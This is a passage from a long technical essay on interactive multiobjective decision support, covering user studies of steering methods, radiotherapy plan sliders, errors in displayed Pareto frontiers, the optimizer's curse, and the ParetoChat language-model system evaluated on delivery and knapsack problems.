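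This supports the case against asking for all preferences in advance, because taking these students' first wishes as final would often have meant aiming for something unattainable. Their wishes changed much less. They gave similar explanations of their goals after the first and fourth rounds, such as putting the economy first or looking for a balance, and by the fourth round they were mostly fine-tuning. The students seem to have learned more about what they could have than about what they wanted, though they had thought about the problem for two weeks and may have settled their priorities before the session.

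A mismatch can also mean that the method failed. Sixteen of the 56 reference point users stopped because they couldn't find a satisfactory compromise or couldn't make the program work, compared with four NIMBUS users and six E-NAUTILUS users. One user complained that they couldn't change the results, and a NIMBUS user reported getting the same solution for different values. A program could prevent some of these failures by explaining why nothing changed, for example by telling the user how much more they would have to give up to get a cheaper plan.

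### Physicians at the sliders

Unlike the students, physicians who plan radiotherapy have a personal stake in the result, and they have tried the sliders that blend treatment plans. Normally a dosimetrist, a specialist in planning radiation doses, prepares a plan from the physician's written instructions, and the physician reviews it. Müller, Shih and colleagues (2017), in *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*, let physicians steer instead, using old cases of 12 patients with brain tumours and 10 with prostate cancer. The physicians had treated these patients, but couldn't look at the plans the patients had actually received.

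A prostate plan took 10 minutes with an average of nine sliders, and a brain plan took 16 minutes with 15 sliders. Both come to a little over a minute per slider, although the brain cases were also harder in other ways. The physicians got faster with practice. The average time fell from 13 minutes in the first half of the cases to 7 in the second half for prostate plans, and from 17 to 15 for brain plans.

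Under the usual procedure, physicians spend about 7 minutes on a prostate plan and 20 to 25 on a brain plan. Müller and colleagues report that steering didn't change the time for prostate cases and saved about 30% for brain cases. They used the faster steering times from the second half of the study, and estimated the usual times from staff interviews and published averages. Averaged over all cases, steering a prostate plan took about three minutes longer than reviewing one. The saving was clearer for dosimetrists, who no longer had to search for a compromise and so saved an estimated 10 minutes on a prostate plan and 45 on a brain plan.

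Two weeks later, the physicians compared their own plans with the dosimetrists' plans without knowing which was which. A second physician, who had not done any steering, also judged the prostate plans.

| Cases and judge | Preferred the physician's plan | Preferred the dosimetrist's plan | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, physician who steered | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Prostate, physician who steered | 2 | 6 | 2 |
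| Prostate, second physician | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The physicians who had steered tended to prefer the plan someone else had made for them, though the difference was not statistically significant and they considered every plan clinically acceptable. Still, controlling the sliders did not reliably give physicians the plan they would later choose. Müller and colleagues suggest that the dosimetrists were experienced and knew what their physicians liked. The physicians had had very little training with the sliders. An assistant that already knows a user well might similarly do better alone than a user who is new to steering.

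The second physician's votes went the other way, which shows how unstable such judgments are. *Advantages and limitations of navigation‐based multicriteria optimization (MCO)* (Howard, Meara and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of head and neck plans in which radiation oncologists agreed with each other no more than they agreed with medical physicists. Without a common standard of quality, it is hard to show that one way of steering gives better plans.

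Physicians reported learning from the sliders. Some commented on how one dose rose as another fell, and one called a tradeoff "a good deal". In one brain case, the physician accepted a brainstem dose above the usual limit in order to treat the tumour better. Dosimetrists usually keep to such limits, so this compromise would probably not have come up under the normal procedure.

Other studies suggest that people can learn to use the sliders, but that using them takes time. In *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners*, Kierkels, Visser and colleagues (2015) had novices plan treatments for 20 head and neck patients, and two expert oncologists rated the results blind. The researchers concluded that novices could produce high-quality plans efficiently. Howard and colleagues report that steering took these novices 20 minutes per plan. In another study they cite, dosimetrists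 took a median of 9.3 minutes and physicians 11.9.

In Howard and colleagues' study of ten throat cancer patients, steering took 27 minutes on average, or 40 including the time to compute the plans. The resulting plans had some clear benefits, such as 2.0 to 3.4 gray less radiation to the swallowing muscles. But the dose was less even, three of the ten plans fell slightly short of the target for the lowest-dose region, and no oncologist reviewed the plans. The researchers concluded that their hospital couldn't spare 40 minutes for every patient and suggested reserving the method for complex cases.

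### Where the load comes from and how to reduce it

Each additional objective creates a possible tradeoff with every existing one, so three objectives form 3 pairs, nine form 36, and 15 form 105. Users also have more to read, because the version of the reference point method used in Málaga shows one more solution per round than there are objectives. A user with three objectives sees four solutions and 12 values per round, and a user with nine would see ten solutions and 90 values.

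*From Overload to Convergence* (2026) studied negotiations between people and an AI system. As the number of issues rose, people reported more mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. A visual decision-support tool reduced the load, and in the most complex negotiations it also made people more confident and more satisfied with their strategy. A negotiation adds an opponent whose aims the person has to guess, so the figures don't apply directly to choosing a trip. But they suggest that much of the load depends on the display as well as the problem.

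The simplest remedy is to show fewer objectives. Howard and colleagues prepared 15 but moved only nine sliders. Their software computes three plans for each objective, plus one more, so leaving out the six unused objectives would have cut the number of plans from 46 to 28 and saved computing time. But an objective that nobody expected to need may turn out to matter.

People can also handle the objectives in stages. Howard and colleagues first locked the limits on the spinal cord and brainstem, then secured the dose to the main tumour regions, and only then tried to spare the swallowing muscles. At each stage they could ignore tradeoffs that the locks had ruled out. Their software also has an undo button for the last slider movement, so users can try a change without having to remember how to reverse it.

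More sliders can sometimes help if the existing ones don't match what people care about. A physician may want to remove a small spot of high radiation, but a slider for the whole organ may lower the dose somewhere else. Müller and colleagues found that a single slider often couldn't express what a physician wanted for an organ. Similarly, a traveller who wants to avoid a long wait at night might only have a slider for total travel time, and would have to keep moving it and checking whether the wait had changed.

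Waiting also adds to the effort, because the user has to keep the problem in mind. In *A parallel algorithm for generating Pareto‐optimal radiosurgery treatment plans*, da Silva, Hernández Escobar and colleagues (2026) try to compute hundreds of plans quickly enough for a planner to explore them while the patient waits for treatment.

The way people enter their requests also affects how much effort steering takes. *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025) compared steering a design program in ordinary language with another method. The twelve participants, most of whom had experience in software development, reported significantly lower workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire when they used ordinary language, and the designs they found covered similar tradeoffs. With so few participants, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

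Finally, software can do most of the planning before the user begins. Müller and colleagues propose that it choose a starting plan from earlier patients' plans, leaving the physician to make small adjustments with a few sliders. *Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool* describes a system that automates the whole process for prostate cancer; a dosimetrist then needs to make only minor changes to most plans. This could especially help inexperienced users. According to *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning*, physicians with little practice find it hard to choose among so many compromises, and their results vary with experience. But a good starting plan may also discourage people from looking further, as the research on anchoring suggests.

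### Exploring first, fine-tuning later

In the Málaga experiment, E-NAUTILUS was the easiest method for exploring solutions with different tradeoffs, while NIMBUS responded best to the students' requests and left them most confident. The experimenters therefore recommend starting with a method like E-NAUTILUS to find an interesting region, then switching to one like NIMBUS to refine the choice. In an earlier survey, Afsar and colleagues similarly considered navigation and the NAUTILUS methods better suited to learning, and sorting the objectives better suited to the final decision.

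The combination is still a proposal, because no student in Málaga used both methods. Users who switched between them would have to learn a second set of controls, which could cancel some of the effort saved. An assistant might make switching easier by keeping the same screen and changing only the question. For a long list of trips, it could begin with three very different ones and ask which direction looks best. Once the user has settled on a region, it could ask what should improve and what may get worse.

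Not every user needs both stages. Someone who takes the same trip every month already knows roughly how much it costs to save an hour and can start by adjusting last month's plan. A wish is probably the least work for users with real targets, such as a €300 budget and a meeting in seven hours, because they don't have to invent the numbers.

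## When the frontier shown is wrong

All the methods so far rely on the figures the user sees. The tradeoffs a system displays (the shown frontier) can differ from those actually available to the user (the true frontier).

Suppose a user values an hour at €30. With time included, B costs €460 and D costs €490, so B is the best plan. But the assistant shows an outdated fare of €280 for D, when the actual fare is €340. D then seems to cost €430 in all, so the user picks it and ends up €30 worse off than with B. The mistake also removes C from the list, because a five-hour trip for €280 would dominate it.

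If the assistant learns from the choice, the mistake can affect later bookings too. D saves three hours compared with B. At the fares on the screen, those hours cost €60, so picking D implies that the user values an hour at €20 or more, which is consistent with this user's €30. At the true fares, the hours cost €120, and the same choice would imply a value of at least €40. An assistant that corrects the fare in its records before drawing its conclusion will overestimate what this user would pay for speed, so it needs to keep the figures the user saw.

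Errors in the other direction are harder to discover. Suppose another user values an hour at €50, and the assistant shows D at €400. Counting the user's time, B totals €620 and D appears to total €650, so the user takes B. D would really have come to €590. This user also loses €30, but paid the fare shown for B and has no reason to complain, so the assistant gets no sign that anything went wrong.

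### Where the errors come from

| Source of the error | Effect on the shown frontier | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing options | A better plan never appears | A wider search finds it |
| Wrong predictions | A plan looks better or worse than it is | The bill or the arrival time differs from the figure shown |
| Interpolation | Points between computed plans are too good or too bad | Computing a plan at that point gives another result |
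| Wrong nadir point | One objective counts too much or too little | Results barely respond to changes in one part of the wish |
| Solver that stops short | Plans are worse than they need to be | A second run finds better ones |
| Objective left out | The figures are right but incomplete | The user rejects the plan that looks best |

A missing option can cost the user as much as a wrong fare. If the assistant never searches the carrier that sells B, the user who values an hour at €30 takes D at its true fare, because A and C come to more, at €510 and €505. The user again loses €30, although everything on the screen was correct.

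Interpolation can make the available options look better or worse than they are. Across a dent in the frontier, it makes trips look cheaper than they are, as the straight line that bypasses C does. In radiotherapy, it often understates what is possible, because a plan computed from scratch could be better than a blend of existing ones. *Projections onto the Pareto surface in multicriteria radiation therapy optimization* (Bokrantz and Miettinen, 2015) reports that earlier studies with five to ten objectives found errors above 10% with fewer than about 20 plans, and needed up to about 75 plans to get below 5%. Some clinics therefore compute more plans than their software requires. *Dosimetric comparison of VMAT standard optimization (SO) and multi‐criteria optimization (MCO)* describes one that uses four plans per objective, twice the minimum.

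The nadir point is harder to find than the ideal point because it requires the worst value of each objective across the whole frontier. A common shortcut uses only the plans that are best on a single objective, which can give the wrong answer when there are three or more objectives. In the trip example, suppose the assistant forgets to exclude a dominated trip that costs €700. The cost range grows from €340 to €520, so the program gives each extra euro less weight, and a user who wishes for €180 and 4 hours gets D instead of C. The NAUTILUS methods start at the nadir point, so if it is too good, they can't reach part of the frontier. For example, if the assistant takes 8 hours as the worst time, the user can't reach A, which takes 11.

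Running a solver again can reveal better options that the first run missed. Howard and colleagues computed the set of plans for one throat cancer patient ten times with identical settings. The software showed that the dose goal for the upper and middle swallowing muscles was achievable in seven runs and unachievable in three. They suspect that randomness in the optimizer caused the difference. A planner who saw only one of those three runs would have given up on the goal. If each run independently had a 30% chance of missing the goal, three runs would all miss it only about 3% of the time, but each run takes around 13 minutes.

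*Influence of optimisation parameters on directly deliverable Pareto fronts* (Wüthrich, Zeverino and colleagues, 2023) reports a more obvious failure. When the researchers traced the frontier by varying weights, the optimizer did not converge on a solution for some of the 31 prostate cancer patients. It converged for every patient when they varied the target dose for the rectum instead.

A missing objective is the hardest error to find by checking figures. Trip D may involve four changes of train, which the user minds but the screen doesn't show. *Supporting strategy selection in multiobjective decision problems under uncertainty and hidden requirements* makes the general point that people may need more than objective values and constraints to choose a final solution. An assistant has much the same problem when it misreads a request, or when it makes a text more formal without checking that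 it still reads well.

In radiotherapy, using sliders to improve a plan can increase the dose to an organ that has no slider. *Comparative Study of Eclipse and RayStation Multi-Criteria Optimization-Based Prostate Radiotherapy Treatment Planning* (Wong, Leung and colleagues, 2024) compared two commercial systems using tradeoffs between only the tumour region and the rectum. Eclipse spared the rectum better, but its plans gave at least 70 gray to 61 cm³ of bladder on average, compared with 38 cm³ for RayStation. Wüthrich and colleagues found that changing the dose they allowed the bladder could shift the whole frontier between tumour coverage and rectum dose by a clinically relevant amount. In *Bi-level Multi-criteria Optimization for Risk-informed Radiotherapy*, Schubert, Teichert and colleagues (2026) object that planners usually steer by the same dose criteria for every patient and ignore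 individual biological risk. They propose a method that lets planners trade dose against that risk.

### Why steering favours plans that look too good

Random errors can mislead users even though they make some plans look better and others worse. Users pick the plan that looks best, and a plan is more likely to look best when its error is in its favour.

Suppose the assistant's fares for B and D are each €60 too high or €60 too low, independently and with equal chances, so each fare is right on average. The user who values an hour at €30 sees one of four equally likely screens. All amounts in the table include the value of time.

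| B as shown | D as shown | User picks | True total | True total minus shown total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €400 | €430 | B | €460 | +€60 |
| €400 | €550 | B | €460 | +€60 |
| €520 | €430 | D | €490 | +€60 |
| €520 | €550 | B | €460 | −€60 |

On average, the chosen plan costs €30 more than the screen showed. The user picks the wrong plan in one case out of four and loses €30 each time, so the average loss from wrong choices is only €7.50. The rest of the gap between the shown and actual cost comes from cases where B is the right choice but looks cheaper than it is.

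James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. To see why it is general, call the plan with the lowest shown cost the chosen plan, and the plan with the lowest true cost the best plan. The chosen plan's shown cost is never above the best plan's shown cost, or the user would have picked the best plan. If each estimate is right on average, the best plan's average shown cost equals its true cost. And no plan has a lower true cost than the best one. Therefore

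average shown cost of the chosen plan ≤ true cost of the best plan ≤ average true cost of the chosen plan.

In the example, these three figures are €437.50, €460 and €467.50. The argument works for errors of any size, whether or not they are independent.

The effect grows with the number of options. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of €60. On average, the best-looking plan will seem €34 too cheap if there are two plans, €70 if there are five and €150 if there are a hundred. A program that searches thousands of candidates for every request makes most of these comparisons before the user sees anything.

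Dropping dominated plans adds to the problem. A plan whose fare the assistant overestimates may seem dominated and disappear, while one whose fare it underestimates stays and can push out others, as D did with C. The user's requests strengthen this effect, because someone who keeps asking for a lower fare is especially likely to end up with a plan whose fare the assistant has underestimated. The same is true of travel time when someone keeps asking for a faster trip.

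The usual correction moves each estimate toward what is normal for plans of that kind, and moves unreliable estimates further. Suppose five-hour trips on this route cost €340 on average with a standard deviation of €30, while the assistant's fares have errors with a standard deviation of €60. If both follow bell curves, the best estimate keeps only

30² ÷ (30² + 60²) = 0.2

of the difference between the fare found and the usual fare. D was €60 below the usual fare, so the assistant should show it at €328, which comes to €478 with time. If B's fare is normal for its kind and needs no correction, the user now stays with B. When the assumptions are right, this removes the curse, because each corrected figure is the average true cost of plans that look like this one. Picking the lowest such figure doesn't make it too low. With a wrong idea of what is normal, though, the assistant would hide real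 bargains.

### Plans on the sliders and plans on the machine

Radiotherapy researchers have measured the gap between the plan people choose and the one they get. In many systems, the sliders blend radiation intensities that the machine can't produce directly. The machine shapes its beam with movable metal leaves, so after the planner chooses a blend, the software has to find leaf positions that reproduce it. *Multi-Criteria Optimization in RayStation*, a description by the system's maker, RaySearch, calls this step dose mimicking. The software may also recalculate the dose with a different method, which can change the figures again.

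Kyroudi, Petersson and colleagues showed in *Discrepancies between selected Pareto optimal plans and final deliverable plans* (2016) that doses can differ between the selected plan and the deliverable one, and warned that this could compromise the choices made with the sliders. Wong and colleagues report that the finding covered five prostate cancer cases and cast doubt on the reliability of RayStation's sliders at the time. They tested newer versions of RayStation and Eclipse on 25 patients, converting five plans spread along the frontier for each patient in each system, which gave 125 pairs of plans per system.

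| Average change from the sliders to the deliverable plan | Eclipse | RayStation |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum dose to 98% of the tumour region (higher is better) | −0.89% | +3.56% |
| Minimum dose to the most exposed half of the rectum (lower is better) | −2.49% | −1.96% |

With Eclipse, the deliverable plans were slightly worse than shown for the tumour and better for the rectum. With RayStation, they were better than shown for both. The change in rectum dose varied a good deal between plans, with a standard deviation of 2.99 percentage points for Eclipse and 2.59 for RayStation, so some plans probably gave the rectum more radiation than the sliders had shown.

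An inaccurate frontier can lead to a bad decision even when the deliverable plans are better than it shows. For one patient, RayStation's sliders showed tumour doses between 70.63 and 73.92 gray, while the deliverable plans ranged from 72.18 to 75.24. The usual lower limit is about 72.2, so a physician who applied it to the sliders would have rejected acceptable plans.

These averages probably understate the optimizer's curse, because Wong and colleagues spread their plans along the frontier, whereas a physician would steer toward the plan that looks best. Howard and colleagues did steer in ten throat cancer cases, and the average dose to each organ changed by at most 0.7 gray after conversion. That is small compared with the 2.0 to 3.4 gray by which steering had reduced the dose to the swallowing muscles. But maximum doses changed by up to 1.8 gray, and in one patient the change put the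 spinal canal over its limit, so the team had to plan again.

Miguel-Chumacero, Currie and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of Multi-Criteria Optimization-based Trade-Off exploration in combination with RapidPlan*, also found small discrepancies and repeated the search only in a few cases that were already close to a dose limit. An error that is harmless elsewhere can be serious near a limit. If trip C takes 45 minutes longer than shown, most users will be annoyed, but the traveller who has to arrive within seven hours will miss the appointment.

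The display can also influence the choice. In *Exploration of clinical preferences in treatment planning of radiotherapy* (2020), Kyroudi, Petersson and colleagues showed the frontiers to people choosing among prostate cancer plans. Those people then systematically chose plans that underdosed the tumour region by 0.5 to 1%. If the frontier's shape guides people, an error in the shape can change their choice even when the figures for individual plans are nearly right.

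### Moving the chosen plan onto the frontier

Bokrantz and Miettinen address the interpolation error after the user has finished steering. As in Pareto Navigator, the program projects the chosen point onto the frontier, but here it looks for a plan that is at least as good as the blend on every objective. It minimizes

max [(*fᵢ*(*x*) − *fᵢ*(*x̄*)) ÷ (*fᵢ*(*x̄*) − *zᵢ*)]

where *x̄* is the blend the user chose and *zᵢ* is the best value of objective *i* among the computed plans. This is another version of the achievement function, with the blend as the wish. The blend itself scores zero, so the best plan scores zero or less, which means that no objective gets worse.

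The travel office that splits its trips among several plans can use the same formula. Suppose its program has computed only B and E, and the office splits its trips equally between them, averaging €370 and 6 hours. The best computed values are €220 and 4 hours. The program now searches all possible splits, including those that use D, and finds that the best is to send 87% of travellers on D and 13% on B. The average trip then costs €324 and takes about 5.4 hours, which saves €46 and 37 minutes. Both averages are 30% closer to the best computed values.

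Bokrantz and Miettinen tried projection on one prostate case and one head and neck case, with three ways of delivering the radiation. The dose to healthy organs fell by 3.1 gray on average. The largest reduction was in a rectum, where the average dose fell from 33.5 to 25.5 gray. The highest doses to some organs rose slightly, and in a few plans the dose in the tumour became less even.

A physician might dislike such changes, because the objectives don't capture everything that matters about a plan. A second version of projection therefore also prevents the dose distribution within each organ and the tumour from getting worse. It avoided these problems but reduced the average saving to 2.0 gray.

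The size of the benefit depends on how coarse the shown frontier was. These cases had eight to ten objectives but only 16 to 20 computed plans, and Bokrantz and Miettinen caution that sliders may not generally leave this much room for improvement. They suggest using projection partly for training, to show planners when a set of plans is too coarse.

Projection can't correct a wrong model. If the program's model wrongly puts the cost of D at €280, the program will move the office's choice toward D even more strongly, because D looks like a bargain. Another round of optimization also creates another opportunity for the optimizer's curse.

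### Showing only plans that can be delivered

A system can avoid the conversion step by letting people steer among plans that the machine can already deliver. But each plan has its own set of beam shapes, so a blend of two plans needs both sets, which makes the treatment longer. If all plans share one set, a blend only changes how long the machine uses each shape, but the individual plans are worse because their shapes can't be chosen separately.

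*Deliverable navigation for multicriteria IMRT treatment planning* (Fredriksson and Bokrantz, 2013) compared these approaches with a third, in which only neighbouring plans share shapes. The test case was a tumour next to the spine, with 60 shapes allowed per treatment. The table gives the largest shortfall from the best 60-shape plans, as a percentage of an objective's range.

| What people steer among | Two objectives | Three objectives |
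|---|---|---|
| Blends of two plans with 30 separate shapes each | 13% | 13% |
| Plans that all share the same 60 shapes | 5% | 9% |
| Plans that share 60 shapes with their neighbours | 0.5% | 3% |

The third approach came closest to the true frontier, but the plan jumps when the planner moves the sliders from one group of neighbours to the next. Fredriksson and Bokrantz tested only one patient, and they note that sharing works less well when the plans differ more. They also describe earlier work with eight objectives, in which blends of two separate plans came within about 10% of the frontier and blends of three came within about 5%.

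In a doctoral thesis, Lin includes the machine's limits in the calculation of each plan, so the set contains only plans the machine can deliver. RaySearch's *Multi-criteria optimization* lists several treatment techniques for which its commercial system, RayStation, now supports sliders over deliverable plans. *Multi-Criteria Optimization for TomoTherapy* reports the company's own test on two patients, in which the deliverable dose matched the dose on the sliders to within 1%.

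An assistant that books trips could follow the same principle by showing only fares that a carrier has agreed to hold. The user could then book any trip on the list at the price shown, but some cheap trips might be missing. The user couldn't see what was missing, so the assistant would need to search widely enough to keep that loss small.

### Showing how far off the frontier may be

When the system can't remove an error, it can still put limits on it. Suppose again that the travel office has computed only B and E. Half of each gives 6 hours for €370, so the true cost of a 6-hour average is at most €370. The calculation that found B also gives a lower limit. B has the lowest total at €30 an hour, so every split of trips comes to at least €460 at that price. A 6-hour average must therefore cost at least 460 − 30 × 6, or €280.

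The true cost, €300, lies between €280 and €370. To narrow the gap, the program can look for the best plan at €75 an hour, the price at which B and E tie, and it finds D. A split between B and D gives 6 hours for €300, so the gap shrinks from €90 to €20. The program can keep adding plans where the gap is widest and stop when the widest gap is small enough to ignore.

Measuring the widest gap can take a lot of computation. Bokrantz developed a method that is orders of magnitude more efficient than the best earlier one, but in the worst case the number of plans needed for a given accuracy still grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Studies of radiotherapy have found slower growth. The upper limit also holds only if the user can blend plans. A single traveller can't, so a frontier with dents can lie above that limit, as C does. And because the program calculates both limits from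 the same fares, the limits are no help if the fares are wrong.

Some problems are too slow for even a few dozen exact calculations. In these cases, a program can fit a surrogate model, a cheap stand-in that predicts the results of the slow calculation. One common type, the Gaussian process, gives a prediction *μ* and a standard deviation *s* for each candidate. The program can then decide what to calculate next by its expected improvement on the best result so far, *f*:

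(*f* − *μ*) Φ(*z*) + *s* φ(*z*), with *z* = (*f* − *μ*) ÷ *s*

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *z* and Φ is the area under it to the left of *z*. Suppose the best plan so far totals €460. One candidate is predicted to total €450, give or take €5, and another €480, give or take €60. The expected improvement is about €10 for the first and €15 for the second. The program calculates the second candidate first because its total could be much lower than predicted.

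This deliberately favours candidates that might be very good, which makes sense for deciding what to check, but showing users the optimistic predictions as if they were results would be a mistake. In *Data-Efficient Interactive Multi-Objective Optimization Using ParEGO*, Heidari, Rojas Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) use a surrogate model to choose candidates, but users see and choose among solutions that the program has fully calculated. The program then searches near the user's favourite.

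Two versions were tested with a simulated decision maker on a standard test problem with two objectives. Each was scored by how much worse its best solution was than the simulated user's true favourite. The version that adjusts weights around the favourite did better than an existing method. The other version picks neighbouring points directly and needs no surrogate model in this phase, but it stopped improving with more calculations when the problem had five or more input variables. The tests don't show how people would react to the slower pace of waiting for each exact calculation.

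The system can also show the uncertainty directly, especially near a limit. If C's travel time follows a bell curve with a mean of 6.5 hours and a standard deviation of half an hour, C has a 16% chance of missing a seven-hour limit. The traveller with an appointment can use that figure more easily than a band around the whole frontier.

### Checking before committing

An assistant can show estimates while the user explores, then get exact figures only for the plan the user picks, before booking it. In the first example, the assistant would find that D costs €340 and tell the user that saving three hours costs €120, not the €60 shown earlier. The user could then return to B before spending any money. Similarly, the clinics repeated the search for patients whose deliverable plans were too close to a limit or past it.

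The assistant should check the closest alternatives as well. If it checks only the chosen plan, it can catch a fare that was shown too low, but it will miss a better plan that the user passed over because its fare was shown too high. The user who took B because D seemed to cost €400 would have benefited from a second look at D. The assistant should also bring back plans that it removed because of the wrong figure, such as C.

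A late correction may not fully undo the error's effect. Because of loss aversion, a user who has already settled on D could stay with it even at €340. Checking earlier, when the user has narrowed the list to two or three plans, would reduce this risk. The user would also be choosing at true prices, so the choice would be better evidence of what they want.

### Forecasts of the assistant's own work

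An assistant that writes software or researches a question has to predict figures that a trip-booking assistant can mostly look up. It might offer a rough answer in ten minutes or a careful one in two hours, each with a different chance of being right. The frontier it shows then consists of forecasts of its own cost, duration and success. Developers can infer little about the accuracy of these forecasts from the radiotherapy measurements, because dose calculations rest on well-understood physics. They have to measure the accuracy separately for each model and type of task.

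Developers can record each forecast before the work starts and compare it with the result. For cost and duration, the average error shows whether the assistant is too optimistic, and the spread of the errors shows how wide a range it should give. For forecasts of success, about 90% of the tasks that the assistant rates at 90% should succeed. But this kind of accuracy isn't enough for steering. An assistant that succeeds at 70% of its tasks would be right on average if it forecast 70% for every task, but that wouldn't help the user choose between a quick plan and a careful one.

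Developers also need results for plans that users did not choose. In the example with four screens, the assistant's fares for booked trips would be €30 too low on average, even though its fares across all plans had no bias. Adding €30 to every fare would remove the average disappointment, but the ranking would stay the same and the user would still pick the wrong plan in one case out of four. To separate biased forecasts from the optimizer's curse, a developer could have the assistant carry out both the chosen plan and a randomly selected alternative for a sample of tasks. That would be expensive with train tickets, but a coding assistant can write a second version of a program for little more than the cost of the computation.

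## Steering by conversation

In the first session with the assistant, the user said that eight hours was too long and that about €300 would be all right. The achievement function then started from a wish of €300 and 7 hours. The user had never mentioned 7 hours, so the assistant had to fill in that number. With 7.9 hours, which is also less than eight, the function returns plan B, which the user had just turned down.

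A large language model, the type of program behind today's AI assistants, can do this translation. In most designs, the language model turns the request into a scalarization, a solver finds the plan with the best score, and the language model explains the result. The language model doesn't have to search or calculate, but it can still give the solver the wrong problem.

### From a sentence to a formula

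*ParetoChat*, by Gökhan Ceyhan of the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, describes a chat system of the same name. A language model classifies each message as a request for a new solution, feedback on the last one, or a request for a summary. "Save this one and find me something cheaper" counts as both feedback and a request for a new solution. To handle a request for a new solution, the language model gets the objectives, the formulas the solver accepts, and the earlier solutions with the formulas that produced them. It picks a formula and fills in the parameters, such as weights or a reference point. After the solver runs, the user sees the solution, the formula and its parameters, and can save the solution, reject it or ask for another.

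ParetoChat can use several formulas, depending on the solver. Applied to the five trips, they might work like this:

| Request | Formula | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| "Balance cost and time" | Weighted sum with equal weights | D |
| "About €300 and seven hours" | Achievement function | C |
| "The cheapest that takes seven hours at most" | Lowest cost, with a limit on time | C |
| "As fast as possible, whatever it costs" | Priorities: time first, then cost | E |
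| "Something between the last two", after B and D | Weighted sum, with limits on both objectives | C |

With priorities, also called lexicographic optimization, the solver optimizes the most important objective and uses the others only to break ties. In the last row, the limits exclude B and D, so C is the only plan left and even a weighted sum selects it.

When a solver doesn't accept limits, Ceyhan instructs the language model to blend the weights behind the two earlier solutions. Suppose a price of €30 an hour produced B and €60 produced D. The average, €45, produces D again, and no other price can produce C. ParetoChat tries up to three times to find a new solution. If it fails, it is instructed to tell the user that it couldn't find another. The user would conclude that there is no solution between B and D, even though C is one.

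Limits can also make the solver return a dominated trip. Suppose its list still included the dominated trip at €330 and 8.5 hours. If the language model turned "around €330" into a cost between €320 and €335, the solver would return that trip, because the limits exclude B, which is cheaper and faster. Ceyhan accepts this risk because limits let users concentrate on one part of the frontier. Users can ask whether another solution dominates the one they have.

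### Fewer solutions to look at

Ceyhan compared ParetoChat with NIMBUS and the reference point method in simulations without human participants. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro played the decision maker and also ran ParetoChat. The simulated decision maker wasn't given the value function that defined its preferences. It received a score for each solution it saw, so it had to explore to find out which solutions scored well.

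Three of the four problem classes involved packing items into a knapsack of limited capacity, with two, three or four objectives. The fourth was a set-partitioning problem, which means covering every element of a set exactly once while keeping two kinds of cost low. Each method had 30 runs per class, of at most 15 rounds each. The table gives the average value gap, which is 0% for the best solution on the frontier and 100% for the worst.

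| Value function and problem | ParetoChat | NIMBUS | Reference points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, knapsack with 2 objectives | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| Linear, knapsack with 3 objectives | 4.2% | 6.4% | 1.6% |
| Linear, knapsack with 4 objectives | 6.5% | 6.2% | 1.6% |
| Linear, set partitioning | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Nonlinear, knapsack with 2 objectives | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Nonlinear, knapsack with 3 objectives | 3.3% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
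| Nonlinear, knapsack with 4 objectives | 3.4% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Nonlinear, set partitioning | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

When the hidden value function was linear (a weighted sum), the decision maker viewed five or six solutions on average with ParetoChat and about 10 to 20 with the other methods. ParetoChat's results were about as good as those of the other methods on problems with two objectives, but the reference point method did clearly better on problems with three or four.

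The nonlinear value function penalized large shortfalls from the ideal point more than small ones. ParetoChat had the largest gap in every class with this function, possibly because its language model tends to choose weighted sums. A weighted sum can always reach the best solution when values are linear, but when they are nonlinear, the best solution may lie in a dent in the Pareto front, where no weighted sum can reach it. Ceyhan suggests instead that the other two methods suit this particular function well.

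Much of ParetoChat's saving in solutions viewed comes from how many solutions each program displays per round. With linear values, every method took six to eight rounds on average, but ParetoChat showed at most one solution per round, while NIMBUS could show four and the reference point method one more than the number of objectives. A designer could reduce that number without adding a language model. ParetoChat was also slower than the other methods, averaging 217 to 303 seconds of computing in the linear knapsack sessions, compared with 23 to 33 for the others.

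Some of ParetoChat's shortfall came from stopping too soon. Ceyhan repeated the linear problems with three and four objectives, this time telling the simulated decision maker to continue for at least 15 rounds. With three objectives, the number of runs that found the best solution rose from 1 to 9 out of 30, and the gap fell from 4.2% to 1.7%. That is close to the reference point method's 1.6%, and the decision maker viewed 11 solutions instead of 18. With four objectives, the number of runs that found the best solution rose only from 5 to 7. The longer sessions took about 11 minutes of computing. Ceyhan didn't use the same instruction with the other methods. People may not continue for this long, since the students who chose washing machines and homes with VIMDA stopped after about two rounds.

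### When a misread wish looks like a limit

One of Ceyhan's demonstrations uses a list of 14 delivery plans. The user first asks for a balance between cost and delivery time, and gets a plan that costs €9,000 and takes 36 minutes. The user then asks for a delivery time "somewhere around 30 minutes". ParetoChat returns a plan that costs €25,000 and takes 34 minutes, and explains that it searched for a time as close as possible to 30 minutes. But the list includes a 30-minute plan for €100,000. Ceyhan defends the result by arguing that this user had shown an interest in balanced solutions. The plan may well be sensible, but the explanation is wrong. A user who believed it would think that nothing faster than 34 minutes was available.

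Something similar happened when Ceyhan tried ParetoChat on a historical snapshot of the company's data, with 449 orders and 284 couriers in one city. The three objectives to minimize were delivery delay, pickup delay, and the couriers' travel time to the pickup points, all measured in minutes. The company's solver accepts weights and priorities but not limits.

| Request | Formula | Delivery delay | Travel to pickup | Pickup delay |
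|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize delivery delay | Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 | 288 | 633 | 4 |
| Minimize it further; what is the minimum? | The same weights | 288 | 633 | 4 |
| The same request again | Weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 | 285 | 668 | 4 |
| Minimize it using the lexicographic method | Priorities, with delivery delay first | 285 | 668 | 10 |

(The weights are in the same order as the last three columns.)

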